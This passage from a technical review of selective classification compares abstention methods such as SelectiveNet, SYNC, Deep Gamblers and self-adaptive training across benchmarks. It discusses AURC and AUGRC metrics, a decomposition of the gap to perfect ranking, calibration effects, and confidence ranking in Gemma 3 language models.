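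Still, the gate's 3.25% is lower than either figure, so the gain at that coverage is real. A breakdown of answers at 70% coverage also shows a gain. Per 10,000 images, SelectiveNet and SYNC made almost the same number of mistakes, 1,986 and 1,983, but SelectiveNet accepted 544 of them and SYNC 499. But at 20% and 10% coverage, plain SelectiveNet ranked by softmax response has the lowest risk in the table.

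On CIFAR-100, SYNC cut the gate's risk at 50% coverage from 10.38% to 3.96%, but softmax response on a SYNC network had a lower risk still, at 3.52%. The gate's risk depends heavily on the exponent. At 60% coverage, it was 6.22% with γ = 0.5, 8.90% with γ = 1 and 12.83% with γ = 2.5, which is worse than the 10.93% of a SelectiveNet without the new term. Softmax response showed the opposite trend and did best at γ = 2.5. The methods performed similarly on Stanford Cars. At 50% coverage, the two gates had risks of 15.26% and 15.53%, a difference well within the variation between runs, and Deep Gamblers with softmax response had a lower risk of 14.42%.

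The SYNC experiments lack the most important comparison. They report an ordinary network's error only at full coverage, with no threshold on its confidence, and omit self-adaptive training. Their networks were also weak. Feng's ordinary ImageNet-100 classifier had an error of 14.3% at full coverage and 1.1% at 50%, and on Stanford Cars the benchmark's ordinary network had a third of SYNC's error at 90% coverage. The setups differ, so these results don't fairly compare the methods. But the reported gains could easily shrink on better-trained networks, whose softmax response leaves less to correct.

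There is some independent evidence that a learned score can rank answers better than the classifier's own confidence on hard data. Rabanser and Papernot trained a separate predictor of the network's loss and used it to rank the answers. It was barely better than the network's confidence on CIFAR-10 but clearly better on Stanford Cars, even when the network had been trained with self-adaptive training. They measure ranking error as the average chance of being right over the best possible set of accepted inputs, minus the same average over the set the score accepts. A learned score can reduce this error only if it uses information in the image or its features that the largest class output leaves out. The SYNC term trains the gate to copy the softmax response, which doesn't supply that information by itself.

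## Larger benchmarks and an account of what limits abstention

Most of the experiments so far used the same few image data sets. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Andrea Pugnana and three colleagues note that earlier comparisons covered at most ten data sets and seven methods. They tested 18 methods on 44 data sets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data.

### Forty-four data sets

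Pugnana's group split each data set into 60% for training, 10% for setting thresholds, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. The methods used the same network architecture on each data set, and tuning ran for 20 trials. The group measured the results at seven coverages from 70% to 99%. The 18 methods include Deep Gamblers, SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training with their own scores, versions of the last two that use softmax response instead, and softmax response on an ordinary network. Another method averages softmax response over ten separately trained networks.

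The data sets differ greatly in difficulty, so the group reports a relative error, which is the selective risk divided by the risk of always predicting the most common class on the same accepted inputs. The table gives averages for the best two and worst two methods on each type of problem. REG and SELE train the classifier on half of the training data and learn a separate uncertainty score on the other half.

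| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, softmax response | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| One network, softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | – | – |
| SELE | – | – | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

Softmax response on a single network therefore had a lower average relative error than every gate and every reject output on both types of problem. Only the ensemble did better, and with two classes its error was almost the same as that of softmax response.

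Deep Gamblers was already well behind at 99% coverage, where rejection has little effect, so its classifiers must have been less accurate. The payoff may be the cause, because with two classes every useful payoff is low enough to risk the collapse into constant abstention that Ziyin and colleagues avoided with a warm start.

Most of the differences between methods were not statistically significant. The group ranked the methods on each data set and tested whether the average ranks differed. At each coverage, between 8 and 14 methods were indistinguishable from the best. Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet were significantly worse than the top methods at one or more coverages. Self-adaptive training never was, whether it ranked examples by its reject output or by its softmax response. SelectiveNet was also never significantly worse when it ranked examples by softmax response, which agrees with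 the score-replacement experiment, but it was at one or more coverages when the entropy term was added.

Pugnana's group concludes that most methods perform equally well when the number of data sets grows, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. With 18 methods and 44 data sets, counting each data set once, two methods must differ by about four places in average rank to be significantly different. The group tested two-class and multiclass problems separately, which makes the required difference even larger. A modest but real advantage could easily go undetected.

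### A side effect on rare classes

On seven two-class data sets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples, most methods rejected that class disproportionately. SelectiveNet was the worst. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of the accepted inputs averaged 0.375 times its share of all inputs. This ratio was 0.413 for Deep Gamblers and below 0.5 for 11 of the 18 methods. Only two methods designed for unbalanced classes kept the share steady.

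If 20% of loan applicants defaulted, a value of 0.375 would mean that defaulters made up 7.5% of the answered cases. The classifier would answer about 26% of the defaulters and 81% of everyone else.

This also makes the relative error harder to interpret. Suppose two methods have the same coverage. The first has a selective risk of 4%, and the rare class makes up 20% of its accepted inputs, so its relative error is 0.2. The second has a selective risk of 3%, but the rare class makes up only 10% of its accepted inputs, so its relative error is 0.3 and it ranks lower despite making fewer mistakes. This may explain some of the poor results of Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet, although softmax response also accepted fewer rare cases as coverage fell.

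*A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification*, an earlier paper by Pugnana and Ruggieri, shows a more basic failure on tabular data. It compares SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training with thresholds on boosted trees. On Adult, a dataset of census records, accuracy on the examples each method answered was as follows.

| Target coverage | Threshold on boosted trees | SelectiveNet | Self-adaptive training |
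|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87.2% | 84.7% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 88.8% | 85.6% | 84.5% |
| 90% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 84.5% |

The trees were better classifiers to begin with, so the columns aren't a fair comparison of rejection methods. But a weaker classifier doesn't explain why self-adaptive training gained nothing from rejecting a tenth of the inputs, which was no better than rejecting at random. SelectiveNet's gate gained almost as much as the threshold did, though it took nearly 10,000 times as long to train.

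### Strict error limits and unfamiliar inputs

Pugnana's group also ran the risk-guarantee search of Geifman and El-Yaniv on 16 of the methods, with a permitted failure probability of 0.1%. The strictest target was a tenth of the error made by always naming the most common class. The softmax-response ensemble's test error averaged about a third of this target, at 48% coverage. Self-adaptive training with the entropy term and softmax response did equally well on error. SelectiveNet with the entropy term and softmax response averaged 1.84 times the target, and REG averaged almost three times the target.

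Averages so far above 1 are hard to reconcile with a guarantee that should fail once in a thousand runs. A few data sets with very few accepted inputs could explain part of the excess, because one mistake among five accepted inputs is a 20% error rate. If the group used the published implementation, its bounds may also have been too tight, as they were in the 2017 results.

The group also tested the image classifiers on pictures made of random pixels, all of which a perfect system would reject. No method did so on every data set. The best method, an ensemble that used entropy as its score, accepted 46% of the noise images with thresholds set for 99% coverage on normal images, and 15% with thresholds set for 70% coverage.

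Two other benchmarks cover more realistic kinds of unfamiliarity. FD-Shifts, by Jaeger and colleagues (2023), treats detecting misclassified inputs and detecting inputs from shifted or unrelated data as one problem, failure detection. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, simple baselines often remained competitive on this benchmark. Rabanser and Papernot cite the FD-Shifts study for the finding that softmax response is often hard to beat.

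Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then studied how the best score depends on the network. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on four image data sets, using three training methods, including Deep Gamblers. They grouped unfamiliar test sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images, and compared the scores on two summary metrics, AURC and AUGRC.

Simple scores based on the output probabilities, the family that includes softmax response, were best at detecting ordinary misclassifications on both types of network. For unfamiliar images on convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were best when the images were close to the training data, and scores that use the geometry of the internal features became more competitive when the images were further from it. On transformers, most of the best scores for unfamiliar images measured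 how poorly a few main directions could reconstruct an image's features. These results concern families of scores, so they don't settle whether the Deep Gamblers reject output beats softmax response on the same network. They do suggest that the features contain extra information mainly about unfamiliar inputs, and much less about ordinary mistakes.

### How the metric can choose the winner

AURC is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which equals the selective risk averaged over all coverages. Lower is better. A more accurate classifier usually has a lower AURC even if it ranks its answers badly, so researchers often report the excess AURC. This is the classifier's AURC minus the AURC it would have if it rejected all its wrong answers first.

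AURC also heavily weights the most confident answers. With ten inputs, a mistake on the most confident answer adds 0.29 to the AURC, and a mistake on the least confident adds 0.01. In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC, which averages the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. Under AUGRC, the same two mistakes add 0.10 and 0.01.

Four made-up classifiers, each tested on ten inputs, show how much this matters. The second column gives the positions of the wrong answers in a ranking of the inputs from most to least confident.

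| Classifier | Wrong answers | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st, 10th | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.11 |
| B | 4th, 6th | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.12 |
| C | 5th | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.06 |
| D | 7th to 10th | 0.113 | 0 | 0.10 |

C has the best AURC because it makes only one mistake. D makes four mistakes but has the best excess AURC because its ordering is perfect. A and B are equally accurate, but B has the better AURC and A has the better AUGRC. A also has the higher area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one.

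A hospital that needs its classifier to answer at least 90% of scans would do better with C, and one that needs answers for only half would do better with D. A single number averages over coverages the user may never need, so the curve near the intended coverage is a better guide.

The choice of metric matters especially when judging gates. SelectiveNet's gate ranks its most confident answers poorly, as its results on CIFAR-100 showed, and AURC penalises this heavily. The comparison on 44 data sets didn't go below 70% coverage, so this weakness didn't affect the results.

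### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot examine what keeps a classifier from reaching the ideal curve. They define the gap at each coverage as the accuracy under a perfect ordering minus the classifier's actual accuracy. Integrating this gap over all coverages gives the excess AURC. They bound the gap by a sum of terms, each with its own cause and remedy.

Take two classes. For an input x, let m(x) be the probability of the likelier class, which is the best accuracy that any classifier could have there. Let r(x) be the probability that the trained classifier's label is right. The terms at a given coverage are

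- label noise: the average of 1 − m(x) over the accepted inputs,
- model limits: the average of m(x) − r(x) over the accepted inputs,
- ranking error: the average of r(x) over the best possible accepted set, minus its average over the actual one,
- sampling: a margin of C·√(log(1/δ)/n) for a test set of n examples, where C is a constant and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

A last term collects practical problems such as incomplete training and shifted data.

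The model-limits term here is the accuracy that the classifier loses to the best possible classifier. The paper instead prints the average of |r(x) − η(x)|, where η(x) is the probability of class 1, but with that term the supposed upper bound can be smaller than the gap. Suppose class 1 has probability 0.1 everywhere and the classifier always answers 1. It is right 10% of the time, so at 10% coverage a perfect ordering would make no mistakes and the gap is 0.9. Since r and η are both 0.1, the printed term is zero. Label noise adds 0.1 and ranking error adds nothing, so the supposed bound is 0.1. With the corrected term, model limits contribute 0.8 and the sum is 0.9, which equals the gap.

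Even after this correction, the terms can overlap. The label noise and model limit terms add up to the average of 1 − r(x) over the accepted inputs, which is the selective risk. The gap can't be larger than this risk, so the bound already holds without the ranking term.

The earlier example with x uniform on [0, 1] shows the double counting. At 20% coverage, the lowest possible selective risk is 5%. A linear gate that accepts only x > 0.8 has a risk of 10%, which is also its gap. The label noise on its accepted inputs is 10% and its ranking error is 5%, so the two add up to 15%, more than the 10% gap.

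The fix is to measure noise and model limits on the best possible accepted set. Then the selective risk is exactly

noise on the best set + model limits on the best set + ranking error.

For the linear gate this gives 5% + 0% + 5% = 10%. This sum equals the gap when coverage is no higher than the classifier's overall accuracy. At higher coverages, even a perfect ordering must accept some mistakes, and the gap is smaller than the sum by that amount.

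For a fixed classifier, a better gate or reject output can reduce only the ranking error. If training the gate also improves the predicted labels, it can reduce the model limits too. Neither can reduce the noise, which can make the gap large on its own. In the uniform example, even a classifier with exactly correct probabilities has an excess AURC of 0.091, so a large excess AURC doesn't prove that the score is bad.

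The formula's sampling term uses the whole test set at every coverage, although only accepted examples show whether the answers are right. With 10,000 test images, a standard 95% margin for the accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points at full coverage and 4.3 at 10% coverage, where only 1,000 answers remain. This margin is too wide when errors are rare, but uncertainty does grow as coverage falls, and many published differences at low coverage come from a few mistakes.

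### Why recalibration leaves the accepted set unchanged

Calibration adjusts confidence scores so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Many methods apply one increasing function to every score. If the function is strictly increasing, it keeps the scores in the same order, so the system accepts the same inputs at a given coverage and its selective risk does not change.

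Suppose four images have scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and calibration changes these to 0.93, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.65. At 50% coverage the system accepts the first two images either way. Calibration matters only if the user has fixed the cut-off in advance. With a cut-off of 0.9, as Chow's rule prescribes for a rejection cost of 0.1, the system would accept three images before calibration and one after. Calibration can move the system to a better point on its risk–coverage curve but can't improve the curve itself.

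Some methods only partly preserve the order. Histogram binning gives every score within a range the same new value, which creates ties and loses the order inside each bin. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for this reason. They list isotonic regression among the order-preserving methods, but its flat steps can also create ties.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order in which inputs rank by softmax response. The thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* had treated it as order-preserving, and the paper corrects this. In the paper's example, one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their softmax responses are 0.576 and 0.512 at a temperature of 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of 3.

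Such swaps may affect many inputs, because a pair changes places whenever the temperature at which its two confidences are equal lies between 1 and the chosen temperature. Rabanser and Papernot argue that the share of inputs affected is vanishingly small because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures, but that doesn't follow. In Cattelan and Silva's experiments, a well-chosen temperature repaired more than half of the poor ordering of EfficientNet-V2-XL, though the benefit varies by network.

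### What narrowed the gap

Rabanser and Papernot compared four approaches on CIFAR-100 with three networks, from a small convolutional network to a large residual one. Each ensemble had five members. The table gives the thesis's figures for excess AURC, with calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

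| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.086 (0.142) | 0.033 (0.052) | 0.031 (0.066) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 (0.008) | 0.033 (0.045) | 0.032 (0.050) |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 (0.116) | 0.028 (0.034) | 0.028 (0.046) |
| Ensemble | 0.065 (0.019) | 0.026 (0.026) | 0.026 (0.030) |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training narrowed the gap on all three networks, by 6% to 15%. The ensemble narrowed it more, but took five times as much compute to train and run as one network.

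The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of method. Replacing the small network with a ResNet-18 lowered the excess AURC by 0.053, about ten times as much as self-adaptive training did on either network. Going from the ResNet-18 to the larger WideResNet-50 brought little further improvement.

The pattern was the same on Stanford Cars. With ResNet-18, the excess AURC was 0.030 for softmax response, 0.029 for temperature scaling and 0.022 for the ensemble. The thesis prints 0.26 for self-adaptive training, which must be a misprint for 0.026, since its text reports an improvement.

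Self-adaptive training did better here than on the 44 data sets, where it had no advantage over softmax response. The two studies used different metrics, and excess AURC includes low coverages that Pugnana's group didn't test. Self-adaptive training also changes the classifier, which Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge mixes ranking with accuracy, so some of the 0.005 gain on ResNet-18 could come from better labels.

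Their separate loss predictor, a small network that reads the classifier's internal features, indicates how much the ordering could improve. On CIFAR-100, its advantage in squared error over the classifier's own confidence grew considerably during training for the ordinary network, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, the advantage was small only for the ensemble.

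So an ordinary network's features can contain information about its mistakes that isn't in its softmax response, and self-adaptive training seems to bring some of that information into the outputs. The measure is indirect, though, because a predictor can also gain by correcting overconfidence without changing the ranking, and the plots show the change in advantage since the first epoch rather than the advantage itself. According to the paper's theorem, a small advantage guarantees a small ranking error at every coverage. The proof omits a factor of 1/coverage, so the guarantee should be ten times weaker at 10% coverage than at 100%.

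### Language models

Rabanser and Papernot ran a smaller version of the study on the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers science, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The confidence score was the largest probability for the first token of the answer.

The larger model had the lower excess AURC on both tests, and Rabanser and Papernot conclude that greater capacity narrows the gap. But the larger model was also more accurate, which lowers the excess AURC even if the ordering is no better. A classifier with accuracy a that rejects at random has an excess AURC of −a·ln a. Dividing a model's excess AURC by this value gives the scale Cattelan and Silva used, on which 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one.

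| Test and model | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Divided by that of a random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge, 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| MMLU, 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU, 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

On this scale, the larger model ranked its answers no better than the smaller one, and slightly worse on MMLU. Its gap was smaller because it made fewer mistakes.

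Rabanser and Papernot also split the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on the answers. For the smaller model, the excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. They attribute the difference to label noise, but agreement is also low on questions that are merely hard, so the split probably mixes noise with the model's own limits. A random ordering has an expected excess AURC of at most 0.368, whatever the model's accuracy, so the model's confidence may have been of little use on the noisiest quarter.

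Changing the score had the same effects as it had on images. Temperature scaling improved the smaller model's calibration but not its gap, and an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both. The experiment didn't include a model trained to abstain, so it doesn't show whether a gate or a reject output would have ranked the answers better than the token probability.
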